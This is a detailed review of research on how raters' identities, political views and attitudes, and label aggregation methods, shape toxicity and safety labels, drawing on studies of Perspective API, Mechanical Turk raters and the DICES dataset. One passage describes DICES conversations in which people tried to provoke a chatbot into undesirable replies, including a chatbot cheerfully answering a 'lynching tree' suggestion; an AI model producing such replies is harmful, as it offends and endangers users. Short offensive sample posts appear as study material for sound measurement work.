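# How raters' identities and beliefs shape toxicity labels

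## How a toxicity label is made and where the rater enters

Toxicity classifiers are programs that estimate how rude, hostile or otherwise unwelcome a piece of text is. News sites and social platforms use them to sort comments for moderators or to filter what readers see, and researchers use them to measure abuse across millions of posts. To build one, a company or research group collects comments, pays raters (many papers say "annotators") to judge them, turns the judgments into labels, and trains a model to predict the labels for new text. Raters often disagree, and the question is how much of their disagreement comes from who they are and what they believe.

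The de facto standard among these classifiers is the Perspective API, a free service developed by Jigsaw, a unit of Google, with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. A user sends it a short text and gets back a score from 0 to 1 for how likely an audience is to perceive the text as toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports peak traffic of 500 million requests a day and identifies 241 papers that use or study the service. The API is still available in early December 2026 but shuts down after December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February and offers no direct help with migration.

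Hartmann and colleagues criticize Jigsaw for not documenting the rating process behind Perspective, including the raters' demographics. When Perspective gives one group's speech toxicity scores that are too high, outsiders can measure the error but cannot tell whether it came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of texts.

Three US studies examined the raters themselves. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 17,280 people and had each rate social media comments. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) compared African American raters and LGBTQ raters with a control pool of people who identified as neither. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured raters' beliefs as well as their identities.

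Zeerak Waseem had already reported in 2016, according to Goyal and colleagues, that amateur raters were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to mislabel content as racist or sexist. In 2019 an earlier team under Maarten Sap found racial bias in hate speech labels and showed that Perspective tended to give higher toxicity scores to text in African American English (AAE). AAE is a set of rule-governed varieties of US English common among, but not limited to, Black speakers. In 2021 Savannah Larimore and colleagues found, in a fairly small dataset, that White and non-White raters judged tweets differently, especially on topics such as police brutality and antiracist politics.

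### Choosing the comments and recruiting the raters

One tweet from Kumar and colleagues' data, which calls its recipient "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic", illustrates the process. Before anyone could rate the tweet, it had to be selected for the sample.

Most online comments are harmless, so a random sample would contain mostly text that nobody objects to. Kumar and colleagues gathered 549,058 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan, and used Perspective scores to fill a quota from each tenth of the scale. In a pilot, raters agreed 90% of the time on comments with scores below 0.1, but only 65% of the time on those between 0.5 and 0.6. To include more contested comments, the researchers took half of their final 107,620 from scores between 0.5 and 0.8. The corpus therefore contains more disagreement than an ordinary feed would. Earlier raters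 also indirectly influenced the selection, since Perspective learned from human labels and its scores determined which comments were more likely to reach the new raters.

Goyal and colleagues drew 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, an archive of about two million comments from a defunct platform for news sites. A third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither. To limit the raters' exposure to abuse, they took only 30% of the sample from comments with a Perspective score above 0.6. Sap and colleagues chose anti-Black posts, posts in African American English and posts with swearwords. Both designs make differences between groups of raters easier to find than they would be in general conversation. This is sensible for an experiment, but it limits what can be inferred from the totals about everyday moderation.

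Identity enters most obviously through recruitment. Kumar and colleagues hired US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $1 to complete a survey and rate twenty comments. Of these raters, 71% were White and non-Hispanic, 81% did not identify as LGBTQ+, and 40% were liberal, compared with 27% who were conservative. Sap and colleagues note that workers on the platform tend to be White and liberal. To offset this, they kept a preliminary survey open until at least 200 Black and 200 conservative workers had answered, but only 13% of the 641 people in their larger group of raters were Black. A labelling project that accepts anyone who signs up will give most weight to the views that are common on the platform.

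### The question put to raters

Raters see only the text of the tweet about the weirdo. Kumar and colleagues left out the surrounding conversation because classifiers usually work without it too, and they acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell an attack from a joke. Raters have to imagine the speaker, the target and the tone, presumably by drawing on their own experience.

The rater then answers a question, which may ask about toxicity or hate speech. Jigsaw's public definition calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make others leave the conversation. This depends on the reader, since a remark that drives one person away may draw another in. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw's instructions to raters were looser, because either rudeness or the expectation that people would leave was enough for the label. Hate speech is narrower, since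 it attacks people or groups over protected characteristics such as race or religion. The tweet about the weirdo may well be toxic, but nothing in its wording makes it hate speech.

Offensiveness has no comparable standard definition. Sap and colleagues scored it by asking how "toxic/hateful/disrespectful or offensive" a post seemed "to you" and how much it could seem so "to anyone". They averaged the two answers because they were highly correlated (0.86 across all posts). The "to anyone" question invites raters to think of other people, so the average does not measure only their own reaction. A separate question asked how racist the post was.

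Before their survey, Kumar and colleagues ran a pilot to see whether raters distinguish between "offensive", "hateful" and "toxic". They asked 300 people what they look for when deciding whether a post fits one of these words, with one word per person, and kept 225 valid responses. Two coders sorted the answers into themes. About 60% of those who got "toxic" mentioned insults or demeaning language, against 55% for "hateful" and 43% for "offensive". Around one in ten of the "toxic" group mentioned off-topic or unconstructive comments, which hardly anyone did for the other two words, and threats also came up somewhat more often. "Hateful" drew the most mentions of attacks on identity and the fewest of profanity. With only 72 to 79 answers per word, a gap of five percentage points is about four people, so the small differences mean little. The researchers chose "toxic" because it generally covered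 the widest range of content, but a broad word also gives each rater more room to decide what counts.

A labelling project can let raters use their own judgment or try to limit it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach descriptive. Raters report their own reactions, and the dataset works like a survey of beliefs, which is what a researcher needs to study how people differ. In the prescriptive approach, raters apply a written rule, and the dataset encodes the belief of whoever wrote it. A platform that has to enforce one policy needs this approach.

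Röttger and colleagues tested the contrast on 200 tweets, with 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group answered whether they personally felt that a tweet was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the guideline group but had only a short definition. The table gives average agreement between raters and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement equals what chance would produce and 1 when agreement is perfect.

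| What raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria question with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria question with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not measurably increase agreement compared with letting raters go by feeling, and the same posts tended to divide raters in both groups. Only the detailed guidelines increased agreement. The experiment measured overall agreement and did not compare identity groups, but it suggests that a one-sentence definition will not stop raters from using their own standards.

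The three studies differ in how far the researchers defined toxicity for raters, which matters when comparing the results. Kumar and colleagues asked "How toxic do you personally find this comment?", and Sap and colleagues also collected opinions without imposing a definition. Goyal and colleagues came closer to a written rule by showing raters Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and one-line definitions of identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Candidates first had to score at least 75% on 50 screening questions, with an explanation after each mistake, and the recruiting company picked the most accurate.

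Such screening may narrow the differences between pools, because people whose sense of toxicity is far from Jigsaw's are more likely to fail, and the others learn from the corrections. Goyal and colleagues kept ambiguous examples about African American or LGBTQ people out of the test to avoid teaching raters a correct answer on the question they wanted to study. The narrowing is therefore probably weaker for comments about those groups, but measuring how much weaker would require an unscreened pool for comparison.

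### From several ratings to one label

Five people rated the tweet about the weirdo. Two chose "very toxic", and the others chose "moderately toxic", "slightly toxic" and "not at all toxic". Kumar and colleagues combine the five answers into one label, a step called aggregation, by taking the median, which is the middle answer when all five are in order. Here it is "moderately toxic". When they need a yes or a no, they count a median of "moderately toxic" or higher as toxic, so this tweet just meets the threshold. If the middle rater had chosen "slightly toxic" instead, the tweet would not have counted as toxic. Two raters can feel much the same about a comment and still fall on different sides of that threshold because one of them uses strong words more freely.

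The median can also hide strong disagreement. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 4, two raters find a comment "extremely toxic" (4) and three find it "not at all toxic" (0). The median is 0, so the label is "not at all toxic", the same as if all five had chosen 0. The average would be 1.6, between "slightly" and "moderately" toxic. The maximum would be 4, but Kumar and colleagues rejected the maximum because a single outlier can inflate it.

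Splits this stark occurred in only 0.03% of the corpus, or about 30 comments. Milder splits are common. Among comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic", only 28% got that rating from all five raters.

The loss of dissenting ratings bears on identity only if dissenters tend to belong to the same group. If that group is small, it can rarely determine the label. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, 16% of raters identified as LGBTQ+. If panels of five form at random from such a pool, about 42% of them contain no LGBTQ+ rater and about 3% contain a majority. When LGBTQ+ raters see a comment as an attack and others do not, the median will nearly always match the others' judgment. Röttger and colleagues warn more generally that aggregation risks discarding minority beliefs.

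Collecting more ratings per comment would make the label more stable, but it costs money and doesn't change who is in the pool of raters. Kumar and colleagues chose five ratings per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. After two ratings, 37% of the comments were within 10% of their final average, and after five ratings, 78% were. For the remaining fifth or so, the result still depended noticeably on which five people rated the comment.

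Goyal and colleagues keep more of the disagreement. Their training label is the share of raters in a pool who called the comment "toxic" or "very toxic", so a split of two against three becomes 0.4 instead of zero. The share does not record who those two raters were, so Goyal and colleagues compute it separately for each pool.

### From the label to the classifier

Training adjusts a model until its scores come close to the labels, so the raters' judgments and the rule for combining them both shape what the model learns. Goyal and colleagues trained three classifiers on the same comments, each with labels from a different rater pool, to see whether their scores would differ.

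Kumar and colleagues tuned the threshold, the score above which a comment counts as toxic, without changing the model. A comment that scores 0.6 counts as toxic if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.75. They looked for the threshold that best matched each person's answers about which comments they would want to see, then did the same for demographic groups. Tuning can make a classifier stricter or more lenient for someone without changing the order in which it ranks comments, so it can't match both people when they disagree about which of two comments is worse.

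The table shows the designs of the three studies. Sap and colleagues ran two of them, one with many raters and few posts, the other with fewer raters and many posts.

| Study | Raters (all in the US) | Texts | Ratings per text | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 17,280 Mechanical Turk workers | 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | 5 | How toxic the rater personally finds the comment (5-point scale) |
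| Goyal and colleagues | Three screened pools, aged 18 to 35: African American, LGBTQ, neither | 25,500 news comments | 15 (5 from each pool) | How toxic the comment is under Jigsaw's definition (4-point scale), plus four subtypes |
| Sap and colleagues, many raters | 641 Mechanical Turk workers | 15 hand-picked posts | 641 | How offensive the post is to the rater and to anyone, and how racist (5-point scale) |
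| Sap and colleagues, many posts | 173 Mechanical Turk workers | 571 posts from existing datasets | 6 (2 white conservative, 2 white liberal, 2 Black raters) | The same questions |

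## How LGBTQ, Black and other groups of raters differ

In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, all five raters gave the same answer for only 15% of the comments. About 53% of the comments had a median rating of "not at all toxic", and the unanimous ones among these account for nearly all of that 15%. When at least one rater found a comment toxic, the five almost never agreed on how toxic it was. They agreed even less on the reasons, and all chose the same set (insult, threat, profanity and so on) for only 0.4% of the comments that all five found toxic.

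### What the survey of 17,280 raters found

Kumar and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each trait changes the odds that a rater gives a rating of "moderately toxic" or higher. Because the regression estimates all the traits together, it compares LGBTQ+ raters with other raters who are similar in age, religiosity, politics, education and other traits, including whether they had been harassed online.

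The result for each trait is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. Odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. The odds ratio for LGBTQ+ raters is 1.644. If non-LGBTQ+ raters called 30% of comments toxic, their odds would be 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The odds for LGBTQ+ raters would then be 0.43 × 1.644, or 0.70, which is a probability of 0.70/1.70, or 41%. The gap in percentage points depends on the starting rate, and from 10% the same odds ratio gives 15%.

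| Rater trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share called toxic if the comparison group calls 30% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.840 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.644 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic comments | Has not | 1.483 | 39% |
| Advanced degree | High school | 1.365 | 37% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.330 | 36% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.238 | 35% |
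| Racial or ethnic minority | White, non-Hispanic | 1.126 | 33% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.024 (not significant) | 30.5% |
| Has witnessed toxic comments | Has not | 0.780 | 25% |

Very religious raters and LGBTQ+ raters show the two largest increases, though these groups aren't usually thought to agree on what is offensive. The gap of 11 percentage points between LGBTQ+ raters and others is large enough to affect a label. The difference by race is much smaller, but it combines Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American raters into one group, so it can't show whether Black raters differ from White ones. Conservatives and liberals don't differ on average, but they may still differ on particular kinds of text.

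The two results on experience are harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have been targets empathize with other targets, and that witnesses may have become desensitized, but they did not test either explanation. People who already tolerate abuse may instead spend more time where they will see it. The survey also asked about experiences with comments "similar to" those the person had just rated, and the researchers acknowledge that the ratings may have influenced the answers.

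Including harassment in the model also affects the LGBTQ+ result. If LGBTQ+ people are stricter partly because more of them have been harassed, that part counts toward the harassment effect, not the 1.644.

Kumar and colleagues report no significant difference by gender, but their appendix contradicts this. Relative to men, the odds ratio was 0.952 for women (p = 0.001) and 0.707 for nonbinary raters (p = 0.003), and both p-values are below the paper's cutoff of 0.01. The difference was tiny for women and much larger for nonbinary raters, but nonbinary raters were only about 1% of the sample.

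When LGBTQ+ raters found a comment toxic, they were more likely than other raters to call it an identity attack (odds ratio 1.27), but the difference was larger for insults (1.39) and largest for threats (1.87). Very religious raters showed the same order, with similar odds ratios (1.31, 1.45 and 1.88). This looks more like a general readiness to object than a special ability to recognize identity attacks.

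### Three pools rating the same news comments

Goyal and colleagues designed their study around particular groups of raters and collected 382,500 ratings from two specialized pools, African American and LGBTQ, and a control pool. The paper reports the control pool's odds relative to each specialized pool. The table inverts these figures, so a number above 1 means the specialized pool was more likely to apply the label. The 95% intervals are in parentheses.

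| Label | LGBTQ pool against control | African American pool against control |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.04 (1.02–1.06) | 1.01 (1.00–1.03), not significant |
| Identity attack | 1.10 (1.08–1.13) | 1.06 (1.04–1.08) |
| Insult | 1.08 (1.05–1.10) | 0.94 (0.92–0.96) |
| Profanity | 1.04 (1.02–1.07) | 1.05 (1.02–1.08) |
| Threat | 1.22 (1.17–1.28) | 1.40 (1.34–1.46) |

Most of these differences are very small. If the control pool calls 30% of comments toxic, the LGBTQ pool would call about 31% toxic. The African American pool did not differ significantly from the control pool on toxicity and was slightly less likely to call a comment an insult. It was clearly more likely to label a comment a threat, but if threats are rare, this changes few labels. An odds ratio of 1.40 would raise the share of comments labeled threats from 2% to only 2.8%.

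The intervals are probably also too narrow. Each person rated many comments, and a rater who is strict on one comment tends to be strict on others. The regression included rater and comment identifiers as covariates, but its overall test has only three degrees of freedom, far too few for a separate term for each rater. It therefore seems to treat repeated ratings from one person as largely independent. The smallest differences in the table might not be statistically significant in a model that accounted for the correlation between one person's ratings.

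An odds ratio near 1 can also hide disagreements that cancel out. Goyal and colleagues compared the pools' average ratings for each comment on a scale from −2 ("very toxic") to 1 ("not toxic"). The African American and control pools differed by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ and control pools on 12.5%. These differences went in both directions, but the control pool was more often the stricter one, even though the LGBTQ pool was slightly stricter overall.

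Two comments show the groups disagreeing in opposite directions. One said that a news story had failed to mention that "the killer was black and the victims were white". None of the five control raters called this toxic, but all five African American raters did. The comment contains no insult or swearword, and a reader has to recognize the insinuation about Black people to object to it. Another comment said of a suspect that "he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". All five control raters called this toxic, and no African American rater did. The raters did not give their reasons, but the control raters may have reacted to the mention of skin color, while the African American raters may have seen a complaint about a double standard. In both cases, the African American raters' reading seems better.

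Goyal and colleagues see such cases as a reason to use specialized pools of raters for comments that mention identity. They point out that 71% of the comments with a large gap mention an identity, compared with about 49% of those with no gap. But two thirds of the whole sample mention African Americans or LGBTQ people by design, so 71% is only slightly more than one would expect. The figure for comments with no gap is probably low because many of them are easy to rate. When all ten raters choose "not toxic", the gap is zero, and bland comments are less likely to be about race or sexuality.

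### How much of the gap is chance

With only five raters per pool, two panels can disagree even if the groups they come from don't differ. If half of a population would rate a comment "toxic" and half "not toxic", which are two points apart on the scale, the average ratings of two random panels of five will differ by a point or more about 11% of the time. That falls to 4% if only one person in five finds the comment toxic, and rises to 34% if the even split is between "very toxic" and "not toxic".

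Comments that nearly everyone finds harmless will almost never produce such a gap, so chance may not explain the whole 12%, though it could explain a good part. Comparing the control pool with a second control pool would show how much, but Goyal and colleagues report no such baseline. The shares for the two specialized pools are nearly identical, as one would expect if chance played a large role or if the control pool was unusual.

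Even the striking examples need to be checked against chance. If half of all raters would call a comment toxic, there is about a 1 in 500 chance that all five raters in one panel will call it toxic and none in the other will. If 5,000 of the 25,500 comments were like that, chance alone would produce about ten complete reversals. The researchers took their examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, which are the most likely to include these chance splits. One of them reads "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family". Four of five control raters called it toxic and no LGBTQ rater did, but it is hard to see why straight people in general would object to it.

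Because the individual ratings are public, anyone can estimate how many large gaps arise by chance by randomly shuffling each comment's fifteen ratings among the three pools and recounting the gaps. If shuffling produced large gaps on 10% of comments, chance could account for most of the 12% observed.

### Why the LGBTQ difference is large in one study and tiny in the other

Kumar and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.64 for LGBTQ+ raters, while the other study found 1.04. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since Kumar and colleagues had roughly 2,800 LGBTQ+ raters and their standard error gives a range of about 1.58 to 1.71. The studies differ in several ways at once, so any explanation is a matter of judgment.

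One possible reason the results differ is that the studies used different texts. Kumar and colleagues favored contested comments, and 18% of their corpus came from 4chan. Goyal and colleagues used mostly milder news comments, many of them about LGBTQ people, with some attacking gay people and others defending them. If LGBTQ raters are stricter about the attacks and more lenient about the defenses, the two differences cancel out in a single odds ratio.

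The studies also differed in their instructions and screening. Goyal and colleagues gave raters a definition and a screening test, which probably made the pools' labels more similar, whereas Kumar and colleagues asked only for personal opinions.

Age may matter too. Goyal and colleagues recruited only people aged 18 to 35. Kumar and colleagues adjusted for age, but they modeled the LGBTQ+ difference as the same at every age. If younger straight people are closer to LGBTQ people in what they find offensive than older straight people are, a young sample would show a smaller gap.

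Kumar and colleagues also compared LGBTQ+ raters with others who were equally religious and equally likely to be parents, while Goyal and colleagues compared whole pools without such adjustments. Religious people and parents call more comments toxic. If LGBTQ raters are less likely to be religious or parents, as seems likely, the unadjusted gap would be smaller than 1.64 even in Kumar and colleagues' data. The unadjusted gap is more relevant to someone recruiting a pool, because the LGBTQ raters they recruit may also differ from other raters in these traits.

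Careless answers could have inflated the larger figure. Someone clicking at random on a five-point scale would rate 60% of comments at least moderately toxic. Random clickers would also be overrepresented in small groups if they answered the demographic questions the same way. The survey's attention check had four options, so a quarter of them would pass it, though raters also had to write an acceptable definition of toxic content. The low odds for nonbinary raters, the smallest group, count against this explanation.

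Cancellation and the missing adjustments seem the most likely main causes, though screening also seems to contribute. Researchers could test screening's role directly by giving the same comments to screened and unscreened pools of raters and analyzing both the same way.

### Chatbot conversations with a hundred raters each

Both studies had only five ratings per comment from any one pool, which makes it hard to tell a group's view from the views of a few individuals. *Building AI for the pluralistic society*, from Google Research, reports that in earlier work by Google researchers, majority labels matched Black raters' judgments significantly less well. This finding led the team to collect datasets with more varied raters and many more ratings per item.

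DICES, a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*, contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. In the smaller of its two parts, 123 US raters each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104, including 23 Black and 25 White raters. The larger part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the US and India.

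Raters judged safety, which is broader than toxicity. In the smaller part, they answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and policy violations. A single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". About 33% of the ratings were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe".

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) give an example of a sharp racial difference in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. 70% of the Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. The researchers suggest that the history of violence against Black Americans explains the gap. Both groups were small, so a 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 7 to 60 percentage points, and the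 researchers picked this conversation as an illustration. The result is still better evidence than a split between two panels of five raters.

Homan and colleagues analyzed all 1,340 conversations with models that account for how strict each rater is and how objectionable each conversation is. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but combinations of traits had clearer effects. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were less than half those of White men.

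These combined results are less solid than the volume of ratings suggests. A hundred ratings per conversation give a precise measure of these raters' views, but how well they represent a whole group depends on how many of its members took part. Only 24 raters, men and women together, are in the Asian category that the researchers treat as East Asian. The models also have no separate term for country, so the result for South Asian women may partly reflect living in India. Allowing race to combine with other traits improved the predictions, but the share of variation explained by traits and the phase of data collection rose only from 28.1% to 29.7%.

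Homan and colleagues also found that age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to the text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a figure caption, "unsafe" ratings decrease with age.

A rater's job made a difference too. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority label for each of the 350 conversations with a label from Google's in-house safety experts. The two disagreed on 34% of them, and in most of these the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The experts write the guidelines for such work, so they probably applied a stricter standard than people answering from their own judgment. A more diverse crowd would not necessarily agree with the experts more often.

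Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) later extended this design to images in *Whose View of Safety?*, asking a large and demographically varied group to judge AI-generated images from 1,000 prompts. Ratings differed significantly between groups, and the differences depended on the context. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses the same data and reports low agreement between the main demographic groups. Five experts also rated each image, and on average about four of them gave the same answer.

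*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) analyzed several datasets of safety ratings and found that demographic information improved the model's fit in all but two. On average, however, it reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only 5.25%. Most of the variation in strictness is therefore among raters with the same recorded demographics. The 5.25% figure reflects differences in general strictness, so it can be low even if groups differ sharply on particular texts, as Black and White raters did on the lynching conversation.

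## How political leaning and beliefs matter for different kinds of text

Sap and colleagues designed their two studies to find such differences, and they asked raters about seven attitudes as well as their race, gender and politics.

The first study, with 641 raters, used five anti-Black posts, five AAE posts and five vulgar ones. The anti-Black posts express prejudice without swearing (for example, "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference"). The AAE posts are harmless remarks about topics such as sneakers and a home studio. The vulgar posts contain swearwords but attack no group, and one is a complaint about mosquito bites. Because each post belongs to only one kind, the study can separate reactions to dialect from reactions to swearing.

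The second study is closer to an ordinary labelling project. Its 571 posts include 113 that are anti-Black and 270 that software identified as AAE. Many of these also contain swearwords or slurs. The researchers asked only one question per attitude to keep the task short.

### The seven attitudes

The table shows what each scale covers and how strongly it correlates with conservatism among raters in the first study. A correlation (r) ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

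| Scale | What a high score means | Correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Thinks discrimination is over and minorities demand or receive too much | 0.703 |
| Traditionalism | Values obedience, self-restraint, customs and respect for elders | 0.531 |
| Freedom of offensive speech | Thinks people should be free to say offensive things | 0.491 |
| Language purism | Thinks there is proper English and dislikes mistakes | 0.263 |
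| Empathy | Tries to share other people's feelings and see their point of view | −0.123 |
| Altruism | Values social justice and equal opportunity | −0.515 |
| Harm of hate speech | Thinks offensive language harms and intimidates minorities | −0.570 |

Several of these scales overlap. Raters who scored high on racist beliefs tended to score low on belief in the harm of hate speech (r = −0.711). The altruism scale has only two items, one on social justice and one on equality, so it probably measures political values as much as selflessness.

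### Results for each kind of text

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. This makes the differences between the three kinds of text much clearer. The table shows results from the first study.

| Kind of text and rating | Rater trait | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black, offensive | Racist beliefs | −0.513 | 26% |
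| Anti-Black, offensive | Harm of hate speech | 0.451 | 20% |
| Anti-Black, offensive | Freedom of offensive speech | −0.394 | 16% |
| Anti-Black, offensive | Conservatism | −0.374 | 14% |
| Vulgar, offensive | Traditionalism | 0.252 | 6% |
| Vulgar, offensive | Conservatism | 0.171 | 3% |
| Vulgar, offensive | Language purism | 0.106 | 1% |
| AAE, racist | Racist beliefs | 0.089 | 0.8% |
| AAE, racist | Conservatism | 0.076 (not significant at 0.05) | 0.6% |

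The racist-beliefs scale accounts for 33% of the variation in ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, about forty times its share for the AAE posts. No trait was significantly related to how offensive raters found the AAE posts.

These shares describe differences between raters' averages over five posts. A single rating contains more noise, so the same traits would explain less of it. The shares also overlap, so they can't be added up. The study admitted white workers only if they were liberal or conservative, which probably makes the correlations with politics larger than they would be in a general sample.

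Race mattered much less than beliefs. Black raters rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white raters rated them 3.59. This difference (Cohen's d = 0.301) corresponds to about 1% of the variation in this sample. Black and white raters did not differ significantly on the AAE posts (d = 0.14). But only about 83 raters were Black, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly −0.09 to 0.37. It includes the difference found for anti-Black posts, so we can't conclude from this study that race matters less for AAE posts than for anti-Black ones.

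In the second study, raters with higher scores for racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive (β = −0.131) and less racist (β = −0.185). These are regression coefficients, so unlike correlations, they can't be squared to give shares of variation. Conservatism had no significant relationship with ratings of anti-Black posts. The study had only about 50 conservative raters, so it could have missed a real difference, but the evidence that conservatives are more lenient on anti-Black posts comes only from five posts in the first study.

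Conservatives in the second study rated AAE posts as more offensive (β = 0.143) and more racist (β = 0.206). Sap and colleagues suggest that some raters associate AAE with Black people and treat any reference to race as racist. Much of the difference may also come from swearwords and slurs rather than the dialect. Conservatives gave higher racism ratings to posts with swearwords, and they reacted especially strongly to AAE posts with the form of the n-word that ends in "a" (β = 0.465). In the first study, where the AAE posts contained no swearwords, conservatives did not find them significantly more offensive.

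### Does the racism scale measure prejudice?

The racist-beliefs scale consists of five items from the Modern Racism Scale, which John McConahay published in 1986. One item is the claim that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve. Someone might agree with it because they dislike minorities or because they oppose government programs in general.

Critics have long objected to this ambiguity, though much of the debate concerns the closely related scales of "symbolic racism" and "racial resentment". Paul Sniderman and Philip Tetlock argued in *Symbolic Racism* (1986) that such measures mix prejudice with conservative positions. If opposing government help counts as evidence of racism, the measure itself partly creates the correlation between racism and conservative policy views. Christopher Tarman and David Sears defended the concept in *The Conceptualization and Measurement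 of Symbolic Racism* (2005), where they found that symbolic racism is a distinct belief system and predicts opinions on racial policy even after accounting for conservatism.

In *Racial Resentment and White Opposition to Race-Conscious Programs* (2005), Stanley Feldman and Leonie Huddy asked white Americans about a college scholarship program and varied the race of the students it would help. Among liberals, higher resentment predicted less support when the students were Black but not when they were white. Among conservatives, it predicted opposition whatever the students' race. These results give each side some support, because the same resentment score may indicate prejudice in a liberal and a broader political principle in a conservative.

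The correlations that Sap and colleagues published allow a rough check of whether the scale merely stands in for politics. The correlation between racist beliefs and the offensiveness of anti-Black posts, with conservatism held constant, is

(−0.513 + 0.374 × 0.703) / √((1 − 0.374²)(1 − 0.703²)) = −0.38.

Holding racist beliefs constant instead shrinks the correlation between conservatism and ratings from −0.37 to −0.02. The racist beliefs scale therefore predicts ratings better than political leaning does, and adding political leaning barely improves the prediction.

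The correlation doesn't prove that the scale isolates prejudice, because some of the posts closely resemble the scale's items. One post asks why there is no white history month, and another plays down anti-Black racism. A rater who believes that discrimination is over will probably find such posts less objectionable, so the correlation partly reflects the same opinion measured twice. The scale is useful for predicting who will object to these posts, but not for establishing why they object.

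### How opposite reactions can cancel

Kumar and colleagues found no average difference between conservatives and liberals in their survey. This is compatible with the results above, because conservatives in the first study by Sap and colleagues were more lenient on anti-Black posts and stricter on vulgar ones. Such opposite differences can cancel out in an average, as an invented example shows.

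| Kind of comment | Number of comments | Liberals call toxic | Conservatives call toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Vulgar | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Neither | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 300 | 120 (40%) | 120 (40%) |

The two groups disagree by 20 percentage points on two thirds of the comments, yet the overall odds ratio is exactly 1. This ratio depends on the mix of comments. With 150 anti-Black comments and 50 vulgar ones, liberals would call 47% of all comments toxic and conservatives 40%, giving an odds ratio of 0.76, even though neither group had changed how it rates any kind of comment.

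Conservatives' leniency on anti-Black posts and their strictness on vulgar ones may cancel out in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, but this is an interpretation that they did not show to be true. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, the leniency was stronger than the strictness, so the two would cancel only if vulgar comments outnumbered anti-Black ones. That seems likely on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan.

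Another possible explanation is the survey's adjustment for religion. Very religious raters were much stricter, and conservatives are more likely to be religious. If religion makes many conservatives stricter, the regression attributes that strictness to religion rather than politics. Comparing liberals' and conservatives' ratings for each kind of comment, with and without the adjustment, would help distinguish the explanations.

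### Separating groups from individual raters

Group differences can also look more certain than they are if an analysis treats one person's ratings as independent of each other, as the regression by Goyal and colleagues seems to do. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) re-analyzed four datasets with models that give each rater and each text its own baseline.

The effect is easiest to see in POPQUORN, a dataset of Reddit comments with 13,036 offensiveness ratings from only 262 people. Maurer and colleagues first reproduced an earlier analysis that allowed for differences between comments but not between raters, and found significant differences by race, age, education and gender. None of these remained significant when the researchers added a baseline for each rater, although the estimates barely changed. For Black raters, the estimated difference went from 0.183 to 0.187 points,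 but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160. The groups in the sample still differed about as much as before, but there was no longer good reason to expect the same difference among other raters.

In the re-analysis of the ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected, only two rater characteristics, neither of them demographic, had clear main effects in all three subsets examined: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether the rater wanted it removed.

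This is weaker evidence against demographic differences than it appears, because wanting a comment removed is nearly the same judgment as calling it toxic. Suppose LGBTQ+ raters find a comment more toxic and therefore want it removed more often. A model that controls for wanting removal then compares them with other raters who share their view of the comment, so most of the group difference disappears.

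The method also makes small effects hard to detect. The three subsets contained about 16% of the data, and each model estimated 1,652 effects. Maurer and colleagues used a technique that pulls small or uncertain estimates strongly toward zero, and counted an effect only if its 90% interval excluded zero. They acknowledge that they may have missed effects that the full dataset would reveal.

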